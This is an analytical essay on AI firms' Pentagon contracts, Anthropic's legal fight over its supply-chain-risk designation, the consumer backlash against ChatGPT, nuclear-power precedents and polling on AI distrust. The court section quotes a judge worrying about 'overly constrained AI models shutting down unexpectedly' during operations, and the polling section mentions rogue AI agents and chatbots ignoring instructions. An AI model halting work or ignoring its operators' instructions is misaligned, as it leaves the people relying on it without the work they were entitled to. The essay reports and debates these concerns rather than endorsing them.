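People who switched from ChatGPT to Claude to avoid military AI moved to a company that also had a military contract. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily blacked out, and published its findings on 8 September. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had signed contracts of the same size as Anthropic's in July 2025. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

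Besides supplying software, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on where the technology was heading and join its staff in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and sets of test questions based on military tasks. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". All four contracts, including Anthropic's, contain that last phrase. It can cover a robot that carries supplies, so it does not show that Anthropic had agreed to build autonomous weapons.

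OpenAI's February agreement went further and let the company place its engineers with military commands. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, which may describe how OpenAI would monitor the use of its models.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces had also used Anthropic's Claude models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had been the only leading AI company with approval to work on classified military systems. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' "firm red lines". Her criticism is fair as a comment on their image, but a company can help an army find targets and refuse to let software attack them on its own without contradicting itself.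 Anthropic's position was not necessarily dishonest, though it was narrower than its admirers may have realised.

Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, says that none of the leading AI companies has a coherent policy on military use, and that they keep their terms vague to give their leaders flexibility.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system through that supplier. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under that law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

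By then the Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude remotely. Once the military installs a model, the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials were left arguing only that they could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the government's later conduct. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

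The second law, from 2018, has a broader definition that covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". An army needs new versions of its AI, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

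Every AI company trains its own models, so any of them could shape a new version in ways the Pentagon dislikes. Anthropic differed from its rivals mainly in saying openly what it would not allow. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, feared that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the defence secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her objection to treating "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. If she is right, the ruling gives companies a reason to keep quiet about weapons they consider unsafe.

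The two decisions are compatible on what the laws mean, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict on free speech. Lin concluded that the government acted because of what Anthropic said, whereas the appeals court concluded that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

As a result, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and those that contractors build for it, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open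 in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration isn't united on the blacklist. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm it after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### A weekend of uninstalls

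The public reacted before any of these rulings. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its agreement, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, according to Sensor Tower, an analytics firm cited in Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement*. One-star reviews of the app rose by 775% that day and doubled again on Sunday. Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States.

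| Change in US downloads, by day | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude | +37% | +51% | not given |

A rise of 295% means nearly four times as many people as usual deleted the app, but it does not show what share of users they were. Suppose ChatGPT had 50 million American app users, and 0.1% of them, or 50,000, deleted it on a normal day. A 295% rise would bring that to 197,500, or about 0.4% of users, which is about three more in every thousand than usual. If 1% of users normally deleted the app each day, the same rise would have meant losing about three more in every hundred.

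Politis gives a usual uninstall rate of "around 9 per cent" a day, which probably describes how much the number of uninstalls normally changes from one day to the next. It can't be a share of users, because an app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose 94% of them in a month.

The fall in ChatGPT's downloads is also smaller than it looks, because downloads were unusually high on Friday. If each percentage compares a day with the day before, then for every 100 downloads on Thursday, there were 114 on Friday, 99 on Saturday and 94 on Sunday. After two days of boycott, downloads were about 6% below their level before the news. Claude's downloads more than doubled between Thursday and Saturday.

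How long the anger lasted matters more than the size of the spike. In the example with 50 million users, a single day at the higher rate would hardly affect OpenAI's business. But if uninstalls had stayed that high for a month, the app would have lost about 11% of its users instead of the usual 3%. Sensor Tower's weekend figures don't show which is closer to what happened. Finding out would require monthly numbers of active users and paying subscribers, and an estimate of ChatGPT's growth without the boycott. People who deleted the app could also still use ChatGPT in a web browser or reinstall the app a week later.

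### Why users left, and where they went

Claude gained users that Saturday, probably more than ChatGPT lost. If the agreement had turned people against AI in general, Claude should have lost users too. Suppose ChatGPT's downloads fell from 100 to 87. If Claude drew level that day, as its first place on the App Store suggests, its downloads must have risen from about 58 to 87. Claude's gain of 29 would then exceed ChatGPT's loss of 13, giving the two apps more downloads in total than the day before. The calculation is rough, because the ranking covers only iPhones and Sensor Tower's percentages may include other devices. Still, it is hard to find any sign in these figures of people giving up chatbots.

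This looks like a company-level effect, consistent with the experiments in which people generalised less from an error when they blamed a brand for it. OpenAI's users could blame the company and switch to a competitor. If a weapon killed a crowd of civilians and nobody knew whose software was in it, people might have no company to blame and no alternative to switch to.

People may have been reacting to something other than military AI. Surveillance gave Americans a more personal reason to object, because they might be its targets and many had told ChatGPT about their health and marriages. Some users were angry that Altman had supported Anthropic's stand and then signed a deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump blacklisted Anthropic. They might have deleted the app over the same behaviour in a dispute that didn't involve the military.

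Party politics also mattered. Trump had made Claude a symbol of opposition to him, so people who disliked the president could download it in protest. A campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions since before the agreement, partly because OpenAI's president had donated to a group that supports Trump. American forces also began bombing Iran on the Saturday of the 295% rise, and some people who opposed the war may have directed their anger at OpenAI because it had a Pentagon contract.

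Advertising had already raised Claude's App Store ranking before the dispute. Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements in early February mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and it had been in the top ten ever since. The dispute may have lifted it only the last few places, although those are the hardest to gain. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, active users of Claude's free version had increased by more than 60% since the start of the year, and some of that growth must have come before the dispute. Other analytics firms found that Claude's downloads were up to 20 times as high as in January, but they too warned that politics might not explain the whole increase.

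The agreements of 1 May can help separate some of these causes. Google signed one without first having supported Anthropic, and no war started the next morning. If military work alone drives customers away, deletions of Google's chatbot, Gemini, should have jumped that weekend too. If they didn't, the anger in February was probably about OpenAI, Trump or Iran.

Businesses reacted quite differently from consumers. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These customers were worried about losing government work themselves, not about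 Claude being unsafe. A company deciding whether to limit military use of its AI would have noticed that the government could cost it far more than the $200 million contract, and that a weekend at the top of the App Store might not make up for the loss.

### What employees and researchers object to

AI company employees supported Anthropic in court, including some from its competitors. Lin's order cites a brief from 38 people at major AI companies, who argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing how AI might lead to "catastrophic misuse". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the appeals court in a personal capacity. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also supported Anthropic there. The America First Policy Institute says its brief was the only one supporting the government.

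The court filing supporting Anthropic had 38 signatories, far fewer than the 4,000 who signed the Maven petition, though signing a court filing takes more nerve. Google's employees wanted their company to leave the business of war, whereas Anthropic's supporters were defending a company that had been in that business for two years and wanted to stay in it, with limits.

Surveys suggest that many researchers make the same distinction. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences what kinds of military work researchers should do. An overwhelming majority opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents were much less opposed to other military uses, and least opposed to logistics software. At about the same time, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown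 University, surveyed AI professionals at American companies and found that most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects.

Given these results, the 2015 signatories were probably right that most AI researchers don't want to build autonomous weapons. But both surveys predate the war in Ukraine and the chatbots that led the Pentagon to seek out these companies, and the respondents may have since changed their views or moved to other jobs. Researchers who oppose such weapons may also still be willing to work for a company that supplies an army. Most of Google's employees didn't sign the Maven petition, and nearly all of those who did stayed at the company.

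## Would a backlash cost society some of AI's benefits?

If an AI weapon turned millions of people against AI in general, society would lose benefits only if those people then used AI less or stopped others from building it. There is some evidence on how likely that is from other technologies that armed forces used and civilians also wanted, and the precedent that should worry AI researchers most is nuclear power.

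### Nuclear power and the bomb

Before 1945, Americans often read that radium could treat cancer. About three quarters of magazine headlines about radiation between 1900 and 1940 were neutral or evenly balanced, according to Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, and attitudes became more negative after the atomic bombings of Japan. The historian Spencer Weart dates the steepest rise in fear to 1954, according to Gordin's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012), a review of Weart's book. That year, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout is invisible and poisonous, with no defence against it. In Weart's view, people who later worried about nuclear reactors were thinking of the same fallout.

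Gordin objects that bombs and reactors were linked by more than images. Reactors made the plutonium for warheads, the same mines supplied uranium for both, and the American agency that promoted nuclear power also manufactured the weapons. People who connected the two were therefore partly right, and so are people who connect drones with driverless cars because they run similar software.

The bomb may even have damaged trust in science as a whole, similar to the field-wide loss of trust that the 2015 signatories feared. Schneier (2012), in *Nuclear Fears*, cites Weart's evidence that the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in science fell from more than half in 1966 to about a third in 1973. In one detailed poll, unspoken fear of atomic war was a main reason for people's misgivings. But Americans lost confidence in most of their institutions in those years, which included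 much of the Vietnam War, so the bomb probably explains only part of the fall.

Researchers have run an experiment on nuclear technology that is close to the one still missing for AI. In *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, Baron and Herzog (2020) first surveyed 904 Americans and confirmed that opinions of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy are correlated. They then gave a second sample of 1,003 people persuasive information about one technology and found that it affected opinions of the other. They think that attitudes to the weapons may drive attitudes to the energy. This is the best evidence that dislike of a weapon can spread to a useful civilian technology. The shared word "nuclear" may strengthen the effect, but AI weapons and chatbots also share a name.

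The effect can't have been overwhelming, though, because nuclear power was popular for decades after Hiroshima. According to *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022), a report for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, between 70 and 80% of Americans supported nuclear power until 1977 or 1978. Those supporters had lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and many had practised hiding under their school desks in case of a nuclear attack. In some polls of the mid-to-late 1980s, support was below 40%. By then there had been accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and nuclear plants had become much more expensive to build.

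The most likely explanation is that the bomb left people with a fear that did little harm to the nuclear power industry until a reactor had an accident. Innovation News Network, a trade magazine, describes research consistent with this, which found that worry about someone diverting nuclear fuel to make weapons was a relatively poor predictor of whether people opposed nuclear energy.

### Accidents, costs and cancelled reactors

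Even the nuclear accidents explain less than people often assume. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island and the news frightened the country, although nobody appeared to be injured. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* tracks a Harris poll that asked Americans whether to build more nuclear plants. Before the accident, supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points. The lead fell to 1 point just afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. It was 12 the following January, so nearly half of the lost lead had returned after about nine months.

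Public opinion had also begun to shift before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, five months earlier, Americans already opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%. Resources for the Future suggests that this earlier shift may have reduced the accident's effect, since many of the people it might have persuaded had already changed their minds.

According to Physics and Society (2001), Three Mile Island left the public ambivalent about nuclear power, and Chernobyl then led a vast majority to lasting opposition. De Kirby and Nordhaus instead describe support recovering to about 50% by the early 1990s. Differences in question wording could explain much of the disagreement. After Three Mile Island, pollsters could shift opposition to new plants by 40 points just by changing the safety assurances in the question.

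American electricity companies had stopped wanting new reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, regardless of public opinion. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, find that about 40% of reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The companies placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, explains why. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years, but after the oil shocks growth fell to about 3%, at which doubling takes 23 years. Interest rates rose to around 20% just as companies were borrowing heavily to build. By the early 1980s the country had far more generating capacity than it needed.

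Koomey accepts that new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed some plants, but thinks the other causes together mattered more. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs without a comparable accident. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) called the huge expense of new reactors a bigger obstacle than public fear.

Italy is the clearest case of the public ending nuclear power. A referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, led the government to close the existing plants and prohibit new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But Italians were reacting to an accident at a civilian power station rather than to nuclear weapons.

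### What the missing reactors cost

A country that doesn't build a nuclear plant usually burns more coal or gas, and the resulting air pollution shortens lives. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, used satellite data to estimate how air pollution varies with the number of nuclear plants. They calculate that the slowdown in building plants after Chernobyl led to the loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. The global loss equals about two weeks for each person alive today.

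Makarin and colleagues call their study preliminary and warn readers not to take the 318 million figure literally. They also could not put a value on the meltdowns that the unbuilt reactors might have caused. The American figure looks especially doubtful because it implies a loss of about five months of life per American, which is a lot for a country with fairly clean air, and because American electricity companies had placed their last reactor order eight years before Chernobyl.

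Suppose the true loss was only a tenth of the estimate, and fear of the bomb caused only a tenth of that. That fear would still have caused the loss of about 3.2 million years of life, as much as if 80,000 people had each died 40 years early. The fractions are invented, but they show why the signatories' worry deserves attention. Even if a weapon is only a minor cause of losing a very useful technology, its share of the harm can be large.

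The same study found that American politicians who received donations from fossil fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against it, though they showed no greater interest in other public safety issues. People with a reason to oppose a technology may make a scandal bigger than the public would on its own. AI has many such opponents, including workers who expect it to take their jobs.

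### Military technologies that stayed popular

The American military built GPS, still runs it and uses it to steer bombs, yet drivers all over the world trust it for directions. The internet, which Welsh used as an example in his reply to the 2015 letter, also began with Pentagon money. Neither is a very strong test of whether military use makes people distrust a civilian technology, because few people have seen a satellite signal or a data packet hurt anyone.

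Chemistry is a better comparison. Chemists made the gases that killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and the public knew it. Germany's first big gas attack on the Western Front, in 1915, used chlorine. American cities had begun adding chlorine to their drinking water a few years earlier to kill germs, and they kept doing so after the attack. Governments agreed in 1925 not to use poison gas in war and left the civilian industry alone. DuPont, an American chemical company that also made explosives, got into trouble in 1934, when a Senate committee investigated the profits that arms makers had earned from the war. The next year the company adopted an advertising slogan that promised better living through chemistry. The accusation and the slogan concerned DuPont's own reputation, and people did not give up on chemistry.

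An accident at a nuclear reactor can release the same kind of danger as a nuclear weapon, whereas a faulty satnav only misdirects a driver. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because chlorine leaks can kill people just as gas attacks did. Chlorine also had an obvious benefit, clean water, that people would have missed at once, but households noticed no difference when their electricity came from coal instead of uranium. This matches de Kirby and Nordhaus's finding that perceived benefits predict support for nuclear energy better than perceived risks do. Similarly, belief in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support for military AI.

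The effect of a backlash also depends on who has to agree to the technology. Drivers can use GPS even if their neighbours disapprove. A nuclear plant needs a site, a licence and billions of dollars, so a determined minority can stop one that most of the country would accept. These few cases ended very differently, and they suggest only tentatively that a backlash does most damage to large projects that need public permission and whose benefits are easy to replace or hard to see.

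By that rule, chatbots should be fairly safe from a backlash, since anybody can download one without official permission. Driverless taxis, which need a city's permission, are more exposed, as are data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which most AI runs.

### Why Americans dislike AI

AI has become unpopular in the United States, though weapons have contributed little to this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none.

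Most of the recent change came before this spring. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and the small drop since then could be chance. Other polls also found negative views of AI, though at different levels. In an NBC News poll in early March, 57% of voters thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). In a Gallup survey with Bentley University, nearly 40% of adults believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Gallup's figure may be lower partly because of how it worded the question.

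People often mention jobs when they explain what bothers them about AI. In the Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). A truck driver in Minnesota said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

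Ortutay and Sanders reported on a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to limit harm to the environment. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, the reason politicians most often give for developing AI quickly.

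Military use is hard to rank against these worries because it isn't among the priorities that Ortutay and Sanders list. Some people who want human control may be thinking of weapons, but others may be thinking of a chatbot that ignores instructions. When Quinnipiac asked what people feared more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The first answer covers war, but also fraud and surveillance. In March, soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools. People have views on military AI when asked, but there is little sign that military use explains why they dislike AI.

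Quinnipiac's polls also provide weak evidence against a backlash. The share of Americans expecting harm from AI did not rise between the March and September polls, although the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia happened during that time. The evidence is weak because many Americans may never have heard of the strike, and it was another country's drone.

### The fight over data centres

Opposition to data centres shows that a backlash can harm the AI industry. In a Gallup poll in March, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant (Fortune, 2026). According to HotHardware, opposition to data centres was about 47% in late 2025, and dozens of local governments have temporarily banned new data centres.

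People oppose local data centres for reasons unrelated to war. Half of the opponents in the Gallup poll mentioned the strain on local resources, such as water and energy (Gizmodo's *Americans Would Rather Live by a Nuclear Power Plant*). In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a local data centre, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use (Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*). A moratorium doesn't necessarily deprive anyone of AI, since the company can build in the next county, but if enough counties refuse, computing becomes scarcer and more expensive.

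This could make a weapons scandal more or less harmful. Opinion may have little further to fall, as Resources for the Future suggested of nuclear power before Three Mile Island. But people already fighting a data centre over their electricity bills would have a new argument, and an undecided town council might be less willing to welcome a company whose software had just killed a crowd of civilians.

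An unpopular technology can also regain public support. In 2025, 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, one point below the record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* But this took decades, and the country built few reactors in the meantime.

### Does distrust stop people using AI?

More than a billion people use AI, including many who say they don't trust it. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that in March 2026 only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as the 22% a year earlier. Distrust may have slowed the growth in use, but use still grew quickly, with the share of Americans who used AI for research rising from 37% to more than half over the same year.

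People can sensibly use a tool they distrust. A student who asks a chatbot for the causes of the First World War can check the answer in a book, and loses little if the chatbot is wrong. Low trust may even make people use AI better, because they check its answers more often. It would be more worrying if people trusted AI completely while it still made mistakes.

Distrust probably keeps some people away from AI, though many people who use it are pessimistic too. In the YouGov poll, about 60% of Americans who had never used AI expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. About 27% of Americans had never used AI, according to HotHardware. If that was also true of YouGov's sample, roughly 42% of the people who had used AI must have expected the same negative effects.

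The gap doesn't show that distrust causes people to avoid AI, since they may distrust it because they have never seen it do anything useful. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change people's trust and then watch what they do over several months. The parents in the benefits experiment only said what they would do, and many of the users who deleted ChatGPT apparently moved to another chatbot.

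Consumer chatbots are also the easiest case, because each user decides alone. Hospitals, not patients, choose the software that reads scans, and their managers may worry about lawsuits, press coverage and nervous patients. If they delay buying good software by two years because AI has a bad reputation, patients who had no objection to it also lose the benefit. Surveys of chatbot users would not measure this loss, which could be larger than any caused by individual boycotts.

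### Secrecy and limits on civilian research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe two ways autonomous weapons could harm civilian research. In one, the public dislikes the weapons and demands limits on AI research in general. The other could happen even if the public supported the weapons. If armies come to depend on machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, governments will regard it as a defence technology. They may then censor papers, refuse visas and restrict researchers' travel, as they once did with nuclear scientists.

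Universities could suffer too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to direct more of their research money to projects with military uses, and some governments to draft universities into weapons programmes. The United States has already blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons.

They argue that such restrictions would not stop the weapons from spreading, because the knowledge is already everywhere and the weapons need only modest hardware. Shield AI, which makes a drone that can fly in swarms, lists a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second. The American export limit for chips was 48 times higher, at 4,800 trillion. Restricting people can also backfire. Early in the Cold War, the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had worked there for years, and he went on to build China's rocket programme.

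Some of what they feared in 2024 has since happened. The United States was already turning away some Chinese researchers at the time. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields", although Trump said three months later that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. The Biden administration also issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced AI models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

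These events support the prediction about governments better than the one about the public. Officials in both countries mostly feared spying and losing a lead in AI as a whole, with weapons only one concern among several. Public revulsion against killer robots did not force them to act. Civilian AI research is also still being shared. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model for anyone to download.

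American voters want limits on AI development, but mainly for reasons other than its military use. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. If Congress responds with strict rules, they won't mainly be a backlash against military AI.

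### When a backlash does some good

Public anger sometimes also benefits society by leading to better rules. The protests against fallout in the 1950s helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which moved American and Soviet nuclear tests underground. As a result, the milk people drank contained less fallout. According to Gordin, the treaty also weakened the protest movement, which suggests that governments can calm a backlash by dealing with its cause.

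Protesters improved civilian reactors too, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Local activists opposing a plant such as Diablo Canyon in California had to learn enough engineering to find its faults and enough law to challenge the officials who had overlooked them. After Chernobyl, engineers upgraded the other reactors of the same design, and the International Atomic Energy Agency tightened its safety procedures.

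AI may need similar pressure. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Vignard (2018) argues in *Manifestos and open letters* that weapons and civilian AI share several unsolved problems, including systems that can't explain their conclusions and fail in unfamiliar surroundings. If anger about a weapon led governments to pay for research on those problems, hospitals that use AI would benefit too.

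But the public doesn't always direct its anger at the right target. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies built few new reactors and kept old ones running past their planned retirement. The old reactors had more accidents, so in this respect fear of nuclear power made it more dangerous. The AI equivalent would be a law, passed in response to a drone strike, that made it harder for hospitals to replace outdated software and did nothing to protect people from drones. A backlash is most useful when it produces rules for the thing that caused it, and the 2015 signatories were asking for such a rule.

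### The politics of refusing

A company that refuses military work to protect AI's reputation may damage that reputation among people who support the armed forces. Trump's attack on Anthropic turned even the company's two limits on military use into a party issue. If voters start to see one chatbot as Democratic and another as Republican, half the country may distrust each one for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

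Nuclear power went through something similar. De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that most Americans rarely thought about it and took their opinions from political leaders and activists on their own side. When those leaders split in the 1960s and 1970s, the public split too, most sharply among educated people who followed politics closely. This account suits their own argument, since it implies that better leadership could make nuclear power popular again. But there is good evidence that people do borrow opinions in this way.

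Opinion on AI has mostly not split along party lines so far. Ortutay and Sanders report that members of both parties worry about how fast AI is developing, and that few Americans think either party would handle it better. A public fight over weapons could end that agreement, whichever side the companies took.

However, companies that do whatever the Pentagon asks don't avoid politics either, as OpenAI discovered when its users began deleting ChatGPT. YouGov found that more people support limits on military use than oppose them, which suggests that refusing some work needn't be unpopular. The objection also applies to companies that act alone, whereas the 2015 signatories proposed an international ban. A ban would bind every supplier, so no company would have to defy its own government to comply.

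### The people killed

Some critics object to the backlash claim on moral grounds. When a weapon kills a family by mistake, they argue, the reason to oppose it is the family's death, and a researcher who worries about the damage to AI's image seems to have missed the point. Most people would find a chemist callous for opposing poison gas because it was bad publicity for chemistry.

The claim can also lead to bad conclusions if it stands alone. If public opinion were the only problem, an army could solve it by keeping its weapons secret or using them where no journalists would see. Autonomous weapons make that easier, since fewer people witness their use. There would also be no reason to object to a cruel weapon that voters liked.

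A defender of the backlash claim can reply that it is about lives too, and that the patients are as real as the family in the car, even though nobody will be able to identify them. Suppose that software for reading scans could save 50,000 lives a year once hospitals everywhere used it, and that a scandal over a weapon delayed it by a year for a tenth of the world's patients. The delay would lead to 5,000 deaths that the software could have prevented. If such a scandal had a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss would be 500 lives. That is a serious harm, though a single bad week in a large war can kill more people.

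The signatories also gave reasons other than reputation, and the argument about reputation may have helped to persuade people the others did not convince. A director of an AI company who thinks war is a matter for the army, for example, still has to care whether customers will trust the company's products.

Such a director would have good reason to want weapons that cause no embarrassment, but that is different from wanting safe weapons. An army protects civilians best by admitting its mistakes so that engineers can correct them, and every admission is bad publicity for AI. Anyone who gives much weight to the reputational argument therefore has to accept some immediate damage to AI's image so that fewer people die later.

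## What could slow the competition or limit the damage?

Armies field weapons early because they fear a rival, and they automate attacks because people react slowly. They also take too little care to avoid harming outsiders, and sometimes skip tests just to meet a budget deadline. No single measure addresses all of these causes. Any country can make its own officials finish their tests, but a government has good reason to stop fearing a rival only if the two reach an agreement.

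### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be a treaty or a non-binding statement. ABC News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might take a more pessimistic view. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026.

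Most governments had wanted more. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how supporters of binding rules lost. On the last night, they gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding treaty. At about 2 a.m. they offered only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by 3:30.

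Under the convention's consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can block a decision. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%. The Guardian noted that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). However, the parties agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions.

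According to ThePrint, Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough. The American government would mostly leave each country to set its own controls in line with the laws of war. Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules, and Britain did not join the 50 countries. In 2018 China said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, which would let every army keep a stockpile ready.

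The laws of war already forbid an army to attack civilians with any weapon, including an autonomous one. But they don't specify how long an army must test its software, and they place duties on people and states rather than machines. If a drone does something that nobody intended or could have foreseen, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible.

### What the draft would change

Negotiators can already work from a text that the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting. The December 2025 version would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, though most of this restates existing law.

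Under the proposed practical measures, states should also restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should make sure that people can switch it off in time, and that it can't significantly change its own mission by learning during an operation. They should test it, including in realistic simulations. The drafters used "should" for all of these and kept "must" for a few duties, such as having an internal system for investigating possible violations of the law.

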